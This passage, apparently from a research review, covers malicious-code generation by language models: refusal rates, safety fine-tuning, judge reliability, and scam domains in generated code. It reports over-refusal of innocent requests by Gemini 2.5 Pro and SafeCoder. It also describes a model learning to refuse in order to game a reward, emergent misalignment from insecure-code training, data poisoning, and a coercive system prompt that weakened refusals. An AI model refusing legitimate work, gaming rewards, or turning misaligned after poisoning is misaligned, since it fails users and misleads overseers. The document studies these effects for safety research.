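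The case is somewhat weaker than this overlap suggests, because 1,991 of the 3,150 requests that triggered all four models named a known scam site. Models that copy that name from the request will naturally agree.

The 1,035 requests that name no scam site give cleaner evidence. In response, the seven newer models produced addresses at 1,853 malicious domains, 748 of which were already in the scam databases. Models are unlikely to produce hundreds of known scam domains by chance. They may have invented some of the other 1,105 from plausible words, since scammers also choose plausible names. Outsiders cannot check, because most of the companies have not described their training corpora.

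A malware scan like BigCode's would probably not have removed this material. BigCode's scan did not cover documentation or Stack Overflow, where a fake service can easily look real. Even in the source code it covered, a short script that sends data to a scam site may not resemble any known malware. Filtering out scam addresses would be more direct, and unlike ransomware, a specific address is something a model can't reconstruct from general programming skill.

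### Larger models and scam links

Chen, Saba and colleagues also tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which share a family and a release date.

| Model | Request names a scam site | Request names no scam site | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.6% | 31.3% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.9% | 40.2% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.6% | 39.7% | 41.2% |

The smallest model produced the fewest malicious programs, but only when the request named no scam site. This is consistent with larger models memorizing more of the corpus, including its scams. When the user supplies the name, the model doesn't need to recall one, and size makes no difference. The pattern also stops at 12B, so it gives little reason to expect that results will keep getting worse as models grow.

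Part of the difference arises because the 4B model wrote shorter programs and included a web address in fewer of them (1,160, compared with 1,269 for the 12B model and 1,232 for the 27B model). Among programs with an address, 41% of the 4B model's were malicious, compared with 45% of the 12B model's and 46% of the 27B model's. The researchers think the 4B model's lower rate may reflect weaker ability rather than greater safety.

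### The limits of the corpus explanation

Safety training that teaches a model to decline malicious requests gives little protection here, because the requests are innocent. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the lowest rate partly by refusing 40% of them, which protects users from scams but also refuses a great deal of legitimate work. The right response is to write the program with a safe address or none at all. A low refusal rate on this test therefore doesn't indicate that a model would help someone who asks for ransomware.

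The test also shows that models probably trained on much the same web data can behave very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both Google models with a training cutoff of January 2025. On the 637 requests for which all seven models wrote code, so that refusals don't affect the comparison, Pro's code was malicious 22.3% of the time and Flash's 45.4%. GPT-5's rate was 25.6%, statistically indistinguishable from Pro's. Google has not said how the two Gemini models' corpora or later training differed, so the gap could come from better filtering of Pro's data or from later training that makes a model less likely to use addresses it can't verify.

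Developers can deal with the problem without settling that question. Chen, Saba and colleagues found that the best of three general safety filters flagged only about 8% of the malicious programs. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check each address lowered its rate from 50% to 29%. The researchers recommend checking every address against a scam database before the user sees the code, which would catch any scam already listed, whatever the model had learned.

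## What happens when only one factor is changed

Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence about causes than comparisons of released models, but only a few have used requests for malware. Others measured related behavior, such as hostile answers in conversation or resistance to manipulation, so their results are weaker evidence about harmful code.

### Adding safety examples to nine models

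In *MOCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained nine open-weight models, seven of them code models, on the same safety data. They used language models to write malicious coding requests in 13 categories of malware. Some were single requests, some came inside jailbreaks, and some spread a harmful task over several turns so that each turn looked innocent. The training set held 10,084 examples. One test set of 200 prompts covered the same categories, and another 200 prompts covered logic bombs (malware that waits for a set date or event), a category the researchers left out of training.

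All nine models were instruction-tuned releases, so the new examples added to any safety training their developers had already done. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each model's size, original training data and earlier training stayed the same.

The refusal rates below are averages over the two test sets. The coding score is the average percentage of problems solved on two standard programming tests.

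| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 8.3% | 30.0% | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 14.3% | 31.0% | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32.0% | 61.0% | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34.5% | 53.5% | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0% | 79.8% | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 3.8% | 35.0% | 57.1 | 56.6 |
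| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 15.8% | 41.3% | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.8% | 45.8% | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 51.0% | 55.6 | 58.9 |

Refusals rose in every model after safety training, by 17 to 31 percentage points and by 25 on average. With 400 test prompts, chance would typically move a rate by about 2.5 points, so it cannot explain the rise. With a safety instruction before each conversation instead of safety training, refusals rose by only 3.5 points on average.

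Refusals also rose in a category that the training did not cover. They increased by 23 points for logic bombs, compared with 28 points for the categories included in training. On RMCBench, the test that includes malicious code for the model to complete or translate, the average refusal rate rose from 30% to 52%.

The average rise is 22 points, although Wahed and colleagues report 28. Their averages for outside tests match the sum of the nine models' rises divided by seven instead of nine. The same error affects the 32.4 points in their abstract, which should be 25.2, but the corrected effects are still large.

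Safety training lowered ordinary coding scores only slightly, by just under one point on average. The smallest Qwen model lost the most, 3.9 points, which fits earlier research that found safety training hurts small models most. However, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost only half a point, so small models don't always lose more.

### Size and safety data together

The five Qwen models form a small grid, with five sizes and two amounts of safety training. That makes it possible to fill in the equation from the earlier discussion of human-feedback training. Let S be the number of times a model's size has doubled from 0.5B, and let T be 1 if the model received the extra safety data and 0 if it didn't. Fitting straight lines to the ten refusal rates gives

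refusal rate (%) = 6.0 + 8.4S + 19.4T + 1.6ST.

Without the extra data, the refusal rate rises by 8.4 percentage points with each doubling in model size. At the average size in the grid, adding the data raises the rate by 23 points, about as much as a sevenfold increase in size. The 3B model with the data refused 61% of requests, more than the 14B model without it.

The last term measures whether safety training works better on larger models. Its value of 1.6 is no larger than its margin of error, so the grid is inconclusive. The evidence that training works better on larger models is stronger if we count the share of non-refusals that training turned into refusals. That share was 24% for the 0.5B model, 19% for the 1.5B, 43% for the 3B, 29% for the 7B and 60% for the 14B.

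Size explains more here than in the large comparisons of unrelated models, where it accounted for only a few per cent of the differences. The 8.4-point figure may still overstate the effect of size, because Alibaba could have given its larger models more safety training. The estimated effect of the extra safety data doesn't have this problem, because the researchers controlled that data themselves.

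Refusals also rose much less steeply with model size here, from 32% at 3B to 49% at 14B, than Carleo and colleagues found in the same family. So how much size appears to matter evidently depends a good deal on the requests.

Before the extra training, the largest Qwen model's refusal rate was 54 percentage points lower on multi-turn prompts than on single-turn ones, the widest gap that Wahed and colleagues report. Young and Moody note that the training set, which is needed to repeat the experiment on newer models, is available only on request.

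### Training a model to reason about safety rules

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate kind of safety training in *PurpCode*. They wanted a model to refuse malicious requests and also to avoid writing insecure code when the request is innocent. Several of them also worked on MOCHA, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes replies that begin by considering what the user wants and which safety rules apply. Automatic checks discard replies that contain insecure code, help an attacker or fail programming tests, and the model trains on the rest. The second stage is reinforcement learning on a much larger set of prompts, with rewards for replies that pass the same kinds of check.

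At first the model learned to refuse, because a reply with no code can't contain insecure code and so always earned the full security reward. The researchers then reserved the full reward on secure-coding tasks for replies that included secure code, and gave refusals 0.8. Refusing still scored higher than writing insecure code, but it was no longer the best response to an ordinary programming request.

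For a controlled comparison, the researchers started from one general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, and also trained copies of it with two older methods for teaching secure coding, SafeCoder and ProSec. The first row of the table covers 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The third row covers 750 innocent requests that may sound malicious.

| Test | Starting model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, first stage | PurpCode, both stages |
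|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to attack requests | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Secure code on ordinary requests | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Suspicious-sounding but innocent requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Programming problems solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Programming problems solved, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

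PurpCode made the model's ordinary code more secure and cut the share of harmless requests it failed to answer from about 10% to 2%. Coding skill barely changed, with a gain of 2.5 points on one test and a loss of 2.1 on the other. A model can therefore be both cautious and useful, at least at this size.

The experiment provides much less evidence about malicious requests, because the starting model already gave safe replies to 99.1% of them. This was partly because every model in the comparison received a system prompt with safety rules. The judge was also lenient and accepted explanations of an attack that gave no practical help. These scores are therefore not comparable with the refusal rates in MOCHA. Malicious requests were also a minority of PurpCode's training data, making up a quarter of the first-stage prompts and under 6% of the second-stage prompts in the recipe for the main 32B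 model.

After the second stage, unsafe replies to the attack requests rose from 9 to 38 per 1,000. Liu and colleagues attribute this to randomness. Variation between training runs might explain an increase that large, though variation among the prompts rarely would. Another version, trained on examples chosen by a different method, scored 99.2%.

### What secure-coding training does to refusals

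Each of the two older methods had a side effect that a single test would have missed. SafeCoder was the safest model in the table judged only by its replies to attack requests, but it answered only about a quarter of the innocent requests, and its HumanEval+ score fell by 31 points. A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on any test that contains only malicious prompts.

MOCHA measured ordinary usefulness with standard programming exercises. Coding scores fell by at most four points, so the extra data can't have caused a collapse like SafeCoder's. But programming exercises contain little that sounds suspicious, so they would not reveal whether a model had started refusing requests from security professionals.

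ProSec had the opposite problem. It made ordinary code more secure but raised the rate of unsafe replies to attack requests from 0.9% to 17.5%. The ProSec model also answered more of the innocent requests, so training it to respond to everything with secure code may have made it more willing to answer requests in general. On a second set of malicious prompts, from a contest in which university teams attacked PurpCode models, 96.7% of its replies were safe, compared with 96.1% for the starting model. The harm may therefore be limited to certain kinds of request.

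The result is still experimental evidence for distinguishing harmful code from insecure code, because the same training improved a model on one and made it worse on the other.

### Adding cybersecurity data

If examples of refusal make a model more cautious, examples of attacks might make it less cautious. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 pairs of instructions and replies about cybersecurity. About 35% of the pairs concern malware, and the collection deliberately mixes malicious and ordinary educational material. They trained seven open models, ranging from 3.8B to 70B parameters, on ten passes through the data.

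The models learned about security, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 71% to 89% on a 10,000-question test of security knowledge. An automated tool measured safety by attacking each model in ways drawn from a standard list of ten risks and scoring its resistance from 0 to 1. These resistance scores fell for every model and every risk.

The steepest losses were in resistance to prompt injection, in which text in the input overrides the model's instructions.

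| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

A model that is easy to trick with prompt injection could still refuse an open request for a keylogger. The test category closest to malware requests includes requests about illegal activity, along with toxic and biased text. Llama 3.1 8B's score in that category fell from 0.93 to 0.20, so its ordinary refusals probably weakened too.

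ElZemity and colleagues suggest that larger models lost more safety, though they acknowledge that the pattern is uneven. The evidence is weak because only one model had more than 9 billion parameters, and its safety on prompt injection fell by 0.65, the same as Mistral 7B's. The largest drop, 0.80, was in an 8B model.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with harmless data, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the malicious material. Some damage would be unsurprising even with harmless data, since Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised harmful replies by 6.51% in models that use all their parameters at every step.

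### Insecure code that changes behaviour elsewhere

In a better-controlled experiment, published in February 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several safety-trained models on examples in which the assistant supplies code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open-weight code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

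The control experiments suggest that ordinary damage from fine-tuning does not explain the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for supplying the flawed code as well as on the flaws.

The first reports probably exaggerated how often misaligned answers occur. The researchers had picked the eight questions that became the main test because the answers were interesting, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that 20% of the answers to them were misaligned. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

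In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They used insecure code as well as sets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice that Turner and colleagues built in 2025 to produce the same effect. They then asked whether anyone could have predicted which prompts would draw out bad behaviour.

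Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training examples. Prompts nearer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes a correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts. When the researchers rewrote a dataset in another format, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions that return the advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

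Training a code model on insecure code could weaken its refusals of malware requests more than it affects its conversation, because a request for malware looks more like the insecure-code examples than a question about someone's favourite music does. This is a guess based on the pattern in these experiments, which used mostly conversational prompts.

### The same insecure code at many sizes

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether size affects emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, from 4B to 671B, on the same kind of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference between the two copies' scores, which removes any damage from fine-tuning in general.

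The table lists the open models that showed a statistically significant effect in at least one of two training runs. The other seven showed no significant effect in either run.

| Model | Size | Difference, first run | Difference, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
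| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67 across 13 models, so size accounts for 45% of the variation. This includes GPT-4o, using an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.89. A repeat of the experiment with reckless medical advice gave a correlation of 0.90.

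Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect becomes consistent only above 200B parameters. That threshold looks doubtful because Betley and colleagues found one of their strongest effects at 32B, and in the table Llama 3.1 70B has a larger average difference than Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein also mention an earlier study of models from 1B to 32B in which the larger ones were, if anything, less affected, though that result was not significant.

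Every model was fine-tuned on the same data, but the models differed in more than size because they came from four families with different corpora and different earlier training. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet the one with additional later training was affected about twice as much as the other. More generally, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, perhaps because they had more to lose.

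The length of training could also account for part of the apparent effect of model size. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly mastered the task of writing insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any misalignment, and became misaligned during the remaining steps. If large models learn such a task sooner, a fixed number of steps keeps training them for longer after they have learned it. Stopping earlier would then remove this part of the effect.

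### Planted data at many sizes

Researchers can also hold the data fixed by poisoning models of different sizes, which means planting the same kind of harmful examples in their training data. Bowen and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) with 24 models from 8 families, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. According to *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), they found that larger models learned the harmful behaviour more readily.

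*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is a cleaner test of size because the researchers trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned training examples needed for a similar effect hardly changed with model size.

Larger models are easier to corrupt than smaller ones when bad examples are measured as a fraction of the training data, but about equally easy to corrupt when the examples are measured by number. These findings are compatible because developers usually train larger models on more text, so the same number of bad examples is a smaller fraction of a large model's training data.

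The pattern may not hold for every kind of harm. In an older experiment that Bowen and colleagues review, planted examples made a 770-million-parameter model mislabel 40% of the targeted documents, and made the 3-billion and 11-billion versions mislabel nearly all of them. When the aim was to ruin the models' answers in general, the 11-billion version was the least affected.

Poisoning studies show what an attacker can secretly train a model to do, but not whether an untampered model will write ransomware when asked. A large model could be easy to poison and still refuse such requests.

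### How large the effects are

Only MOCHA measures the effects of model size and safety training on the same scale for malware requests. In its Qwen models, training on about 10,000 safety examples raised refusals as much as nearly three doublings in size. The safety data raised refusals by at least 17 points in all nine models. Before safety training, the gap between neighbouring Qwen sizes ranged from 2.5 to 18 points. The effect of safety data was therefore more consistent, although a 28-fold increase in size was associated with a larger total change, of 41 points.

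Other training data can have an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. ProSec's secure-coding examples lowered the rate of safe replies to attack requests by 17 points. That result comes from a different test with a much less strict judge, so it is only a rough guide to how the two datasets would compare on the same prompts.

The security scores in CyberLLMInstruct and the alignment scores in the emergent-misalignment experiments don't convert into refusal rates, but comparisons within one experiment are still possible. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment in 28% of runs trained on insecure code and in all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice. So at a fixed size, the content of the data could determine whether a model changed noticeably, while size mainly affected how much it changed.

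### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained models of several sizes on one corpus, with and without safety training, and then tested them on malware requests. MOCHA comes closest, but it started with finished models that their makers had already trained to refuse some requests. The poisoning study that trained models from scratch controlled size properly, but it addressed a different question.

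A full experiment would train base models of, say, 1B, 7B and 30B parameters on the same text. The researchers would make two copies of each and teach both to follow instructions. One copy would also train on examples of refusal, and the other on an equal number of ordinary examples to keep the amount of training equal. All six models would then answer the same malware requests. The researchers would have to count non-answers separately and check whether the code runs. Repeating the experiment with malware filtered out of the original training text would test the effect of training data and bring the number of models to twelve.

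Most of the cost comes from training the base models. A cheaper experiment could start from an open family such as OLMo, provided its base models were all trained on the same text. Orgad and colleagues studied a 7B OLMo model, and Li, Dai and colleagues studied a 32B one.

The three explanations predict different results. If size causes refusals, larger models should refuse more even when trained without examples of refusal. If safety training causes refusals, and larger models refuse more only because their developers could afford that training, then models trained without those examples should comply at every size, and the gap between copies trained with and without them should stay about the same. A gap that widens with size would mean that safety training works better on larger models. If training data matters most, filtering malware out of it should change the results more than changing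 model size or safety training.

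## Whether refusal rates of different models can be compared

Researchers who study the effects of model size, safety training or training data count how often models refuse harmful requests. They count refusals in different ways, and the differences are large enough to change which model looks safer.

### Harmful answers with a warning

In Ionescu's test, whether Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B looks safer depends on how harmful answers that include a warning are scored. If they count as harmful, the 8B model looks safer, with 368 passes against 316 for the 70B model. If a warning is considered enough, the 70B model looks safer, with 29 harmful answers that lack one against 42 for the 8B model. Chance could easily explain the second gap, but not the first.

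The same choice can reverse a conclusion about safety training. Google trained Gemma 1.1 7B to avoid harmful replies, while Mistral 7B v0.2 apparently had no dedicated safety training. Gemma passed slightly more often, 354 times against 331, but it also gave more harmful answers without a warning, 69 against 15. A reader who counted only those answers might conclude that safety training had made Gemma more harmful.

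Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a warning can show that the model recognised a risk and may make the user reconsider, but they say it can also create a false sense of security. For malware, the case for warnings seems weak, since someone who asks for ransomware already knows that it does harm.

Counting warned answers as harmful is also practical, because labellers often miss the warnings. Many disagreements between the three Delft labellers arose because one of them overlooked a short caution in a long reply. Most of the others were about whether a reply gave enough help to count as a harmless alternative instead of a refusal, which doesn't matter if both count as safe. Ionescu's judge model had similar trouble with warnings. It counted 29 passes to Ionescu's 28, but only 41 harmful answers without a warning to Ionescu's 48.

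Filters outside the model also affect the count. When a hosted Google model stopped mid-reply and apologised, Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted the reply as harmless because they were testing each product as a whole. This approach is reasonable for a customer choosing a product, but it makes hosted models look more cautious than their training alone would make them.

### Three judges, three refusal rates

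The average refusal rates that Li and colleagues published for MalwareBench's altered requests don't show the large differences between their three judge models. The table below shows refusal rates according to each judge, with group averages and correlations calculated from the published rates.

| Models tested | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 models | 45% | 63% | 41% |
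| 15 code models | 44% | 66% | 37% |
| 14 general models | 47% | 61% | 45% |
| CodeGen 350M | 43% | 81% | 40% |
| Code Llama 7B | 47% | 59% | 39% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 41% | 74% | 27% |
| Correlation between size and refusal, 19 open-weight models | -0.22 | -0.51 | -0.04 |

Code models have a higher measured refusal rate than general models when GPT-4o-mini is the judge, but a lower one with either of the other two judges. Whether specialising in code appears to weaken refusals therefore depends on the judge.

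The relationship found between model size and refusal also depends on whether a researcher uses GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3. A researcher who used only GPT-4o-mini would report that larger models refuse significantly less often, while one who used only Llama 3.3 would report no relationship. The correlations use the logarithm of model size, and with 19 models a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level.

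As a judge, GPT-4o-mini probably counts many non-answers as refusals. The refusal rates from the three judges are close for OpenAI's o1, between 76% and 79%, and differ most for weak code models such as CodeGen and StarCoder2. Since most of the weakest models in the test are small code models, counting non-answers as refusals would inflate the refusal rates of both small models and code models.

Comparisons within a model family are more reliable. In each of the five families with two sizes, all three judges agree on which size refused more, but not on how much more. The refusal rate of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B was 22, 8 or 33 percentage points higher than that of the 16B version, depending on the judge.

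### Checking the judges against people

Li and colleagues also had three experts label 300 replies. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on whether a reply was a refusal 89.7% of the time, Llama 3.3 87.0% and GPT-4o-mini 74.0%. The next table treats the two kinds of error as shares of all 300 replies. The paper doesn't define them precisely, but this reading fits the judges' overall rates.

| Judge | Answers labelled as refusals | Refusals labelled as answers | Average refusal rate, 29 models | Rate after correction |
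|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 3.0% | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.7% | 1.3% | 63.2% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 10.0% | 40.7% | 47.7% |

The corrected rate subtracts replies wrongly counted as refusals and adds refusals that were missed. If the 300 replies were typical, the three judges' corrected rates differ by about 8 points instead of 23, and the average refusal rate is about 43%. The published average of 49.7% is probably too high.

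The same correction works less well for a single model. It changes StarCoder2 15B's three rates to 36%, 51% and 34%, which still differ by up to 16 points. A judge's average error rate does not reliably predict its errors on an unusual model, and 300 replies spread over 29 models would give only about ten per model.

A judge might also favour its own replies, since all three judges were among the models tested. There is little sign of this. Llama 3.3 gave itself a refusal rate 3.6 points lower than GPT-4o gave it, but its rates averaged 4.4 points lower than GPT-4o's across all 29 models.

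Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 models, when used as judges, refused to label replies that contained illicit material. Dropping those replies from the count would remove many of the most harmful ones and make the models that wrote them look safer. The type of classifier they used instead had an average kappa of 0.82 with the human labels, somewhat below the agreement between the human labellers.

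### Two versions of StarCoder2

StarCoder2 15B has an average refusal rate of 47% in MalwareBench, but it never passed Ionescu's test. The two studies almost certainly used different models, so these results probably don't contradict each other.

Ionescu lists the exact release of StarCoder2, which is the instruction-tuned one, while Li and colleagues don't label theirs as instruction-tuned. Their labels aren't fully reliable, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is labeled as instruction-tuned in some tables and not in others. A sample reply is stronger evidence that they tested the base model. StarCoder2 first continued the user's request by adding another wish, as a base model would be expected to, and only then gave some general advice.

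### Finding refusals by keyword

Searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" takes less work. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) used this method in *WildCode Revisited* on coding requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They sent these to several models and looked for refusals among the requests that ChatGPT had originally answered with code.

| Type of phrase in the reply | Conversations | Conversations in which the user later got code |
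|---|---|---|
| Says that it cannot do something | 1,085 | 26 |
| Apologises | 533 | 25 |
| Mentions illegality | 152 | 40 |
| Gives a security reason | 41 | 0 |
| Mentions malware | 34 | 7 |
| Mentions a policy violation | 14 | 14 |

Fewer than 2% of the 1,859 refusals mention malware. Many of the 1,085 in the first row had nothing to do with safety. Some users had asked for a complete banking system or left out information the model needed. A keyword search would count all of these as refusals, so a model that often declines large jobs could look cautious about malware.

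The last column shows that seven of the 34 conversations in which the model mentioned malware still ended with code after the user followed up. A refusal rate based on first replies counts those seven as refusals. The true number may be higher in the two largest groups, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model to pick out likely cases there before checking them by hand.

### Requests for programs and requests for explanations

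Even with perfect labels, refusal rates would be hard to compare because test sets contain different requests. In three papers from May 2026, Young and Moody focus on one such difference, between requests for a working program and requests for harmful knowledge. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) point out that two models could have the same overall refusal rate even if one refuses only to write malware and the other refuses only to discuss it.

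The mix of requests in a test can also change which model ranks higher. In AdvBench, a general set of 520 harmful prompts from 2023, 129 prompts (25%) ask for executable code, compared with almost all of those in MalwareBench. The next table shows what two invented models would score on tests with those mixes.

| Invented model | Refuses knowledge requests | Refuses code requests | Score with 25% code requests | Score with only code requests |
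|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 58% | 50% |

Model A looks safer on the first test and model B looks safer on the second, although neither model has changed. The second test is the relevant one for malware.

In the unpublished benchmark of thirteen code models that Young and Moody cite in their review, the gap between refusal rates for knowledge requests and code requests ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Switching from AdvBench's mix of the two to code requests alone would lower the refusal rate by about 3 points for the model with the narrowest gap and by about 54 for the model with the widest.

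The thirteen models refused nearly all the knowledge requests, so a test of only those requests would make the models look about equally safe. Their refusal rates differed more on the code requests. If refusals of knowledge requests were close to 100%, the model with the widest gap between the two rates refused at most about 28% of the code requests.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of requests. Young and Moody took their entire knowledge set for this benchmark from AdvBench, which also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation. Models with safety training refuse nearly all of these blunt requests when they are undisguised. A fairer test would pair each request for a program with a request to explain the same kind of program. Without the full results, we can't tell how much of the gap would remain or which models had the widest gaps.

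### How well the labels agree

Young and Moody's first bank contains labels for 3,133 prompts from four test sets. Five judge models decided whether each prompt asked for code or knowledge, and each prompt received the label that most of them chose. Young and Moody report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876 and unanimous judgments on 69.3% of the prompts.

Those two figures can't both describe the whole bank. When five judges split four to one, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of judges agree. Even if every prompt without a unanimous label had split that way, average agreement would be

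0.693 + 0.307 × 0.6 = 0.877.

With two labels, the agreement expected by chance is at least 0.5, so kappa can be at most (0.877 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.75. The published kappa may cover only the prompts that all five judges labeled.

The second bank has 6,675 prompts from eight test sets, and its figures are consistent with each other. Young and Moody kept one of the first five judges, Qwen3-Coder-Next, and replaced the other four with models that other researchers could use cheaply. All five judges agreed on 76.9% of prompts, at least four agreed on 95.0%, and kappa was 0.767. The old and new panels gave the same majority label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts they both judged, so the distinction between code and knowledge doesn't depend much on which panel applies it.

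All these figures describe labels on requests. Ranking models depends on whether judges agree about which replies are refusals, which is a harder question. Young and Moody's review found that none of the thirteen public test sets reports a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters for its refusal labels. Some makers labelled replies themselves, and others used automatic classifiers or checked what happened when the code ran. MalwareBench comes closer than most because it compares judges with experts, but it reports only plain percentages. The Delft collection reports a chance-corrected measure but isn't one of the thirteen.

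Kappa can be close to zero even when judges agree on almost every item, if nearly all items get the same label. If two judges each label 99% of prompts as code, they would agree on about 98% of prompts by chance, so an actual agreement of 98% gives a kappa of about zero. This happened in four of the eight test sets in the larger bank. Judges agreed on MalwareBench's prompts 98.9% of the time on average, yet kappa was close to zero. The same would happen to refusal labels for a model like StarCoder2 Instruct, which never refused. Reporting the percentage of agreement alongside kappa avoids the confusion.

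### One model on several tests

The same model can have very different refusal rates in different tests. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's refusal rate was 34.5% in MOCHA before extra safety training, about 50% in MalwareBench, and either 73% or 5% in the test by Carleo and colleagues, depending on the dataset.

On MOCHA, the 14B version clearly refused more often than the 7B version. But someone who compared the 14B model's refusal rate on MOCHA (49%) with the 7B model's rate on MalwareBench would conclude that doubling the model's size made no difference.

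The requests also vary in subject. Young and Moody needed 22 categories to cover the thirteen sets. One set, CIRCLE, consists of requests to run code that uses up a computer's processor time, memory or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of them and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. These low rates don't show that either model would write ransomware, because heavy use of memory is common in ordinary programs.

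### The wording of a request

Refusal rates can also depend on how detailed the requests are. MalwareBench's original requests include 93 general ones, such as a request for a type of malware, and 227 that name specific features or weaknesses. On average, the twelve models with published results refused 47% of the general requests and 67% of the detailed ones. Detail may make the harm easier to recognise.

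Ionescu's results mostly show the opposite. Llama 3 70B, WizardLM 2 7B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Qwen2 7B were more likely to give a harmful answer when the request was more specific, while CodeGemma was less likely to. All five effects were significant at the lenient 10% level. With 16 models, one or two would pass by chance, so at least some of the effects are probably real. But "specific" may mean different things in the two studies. A detail about the victim might suggest malice in a way that the name of a programming language does not.

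Whether a larger model refuses more often than a smaller one can depend on how detailed the requests are. In MalwareBench, Llama 3 8B refused 44% of the general requests, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, refused 32%. DeepSeek-R1 refused more of the detailed requests (63% against 58%). Neither gap is wide enough to rule out chance, but a test with only one kind of request would not show the reversal.

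### System prompts and sampling settings

A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the conversation starts. Ionescu repeated the malware test with a system prompt that Dolphin's maker wrote to coerce models into complying. The prompt lowered the pass rates of Mistral 7B v0.2 and Mixtral 8x7B the most, and it also lowered Dolphin's.

The pressure in the system prompt had the opposite effect on other models. Llama 3 70B passed much more often than before, and Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma gave almost no harmful answers. Gemma's replies objected to the pressure itself, so the change may be weak evidence of how well it recognises malware. It might also have refused harmless requests, such as one for a calculator, but Ionescu didn't test any. Ionescu published these results only as a chart.

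The effect matters for comparisons because people who run open-weight models write their own system prompts. Llama 3 70B came thirteenth of the 16 models in the ordinary test, and that rank is a poor guide to how it would respond under pressure. A mild instruction to be safe, like the one tested in MOCHA, seems to make much less difference.

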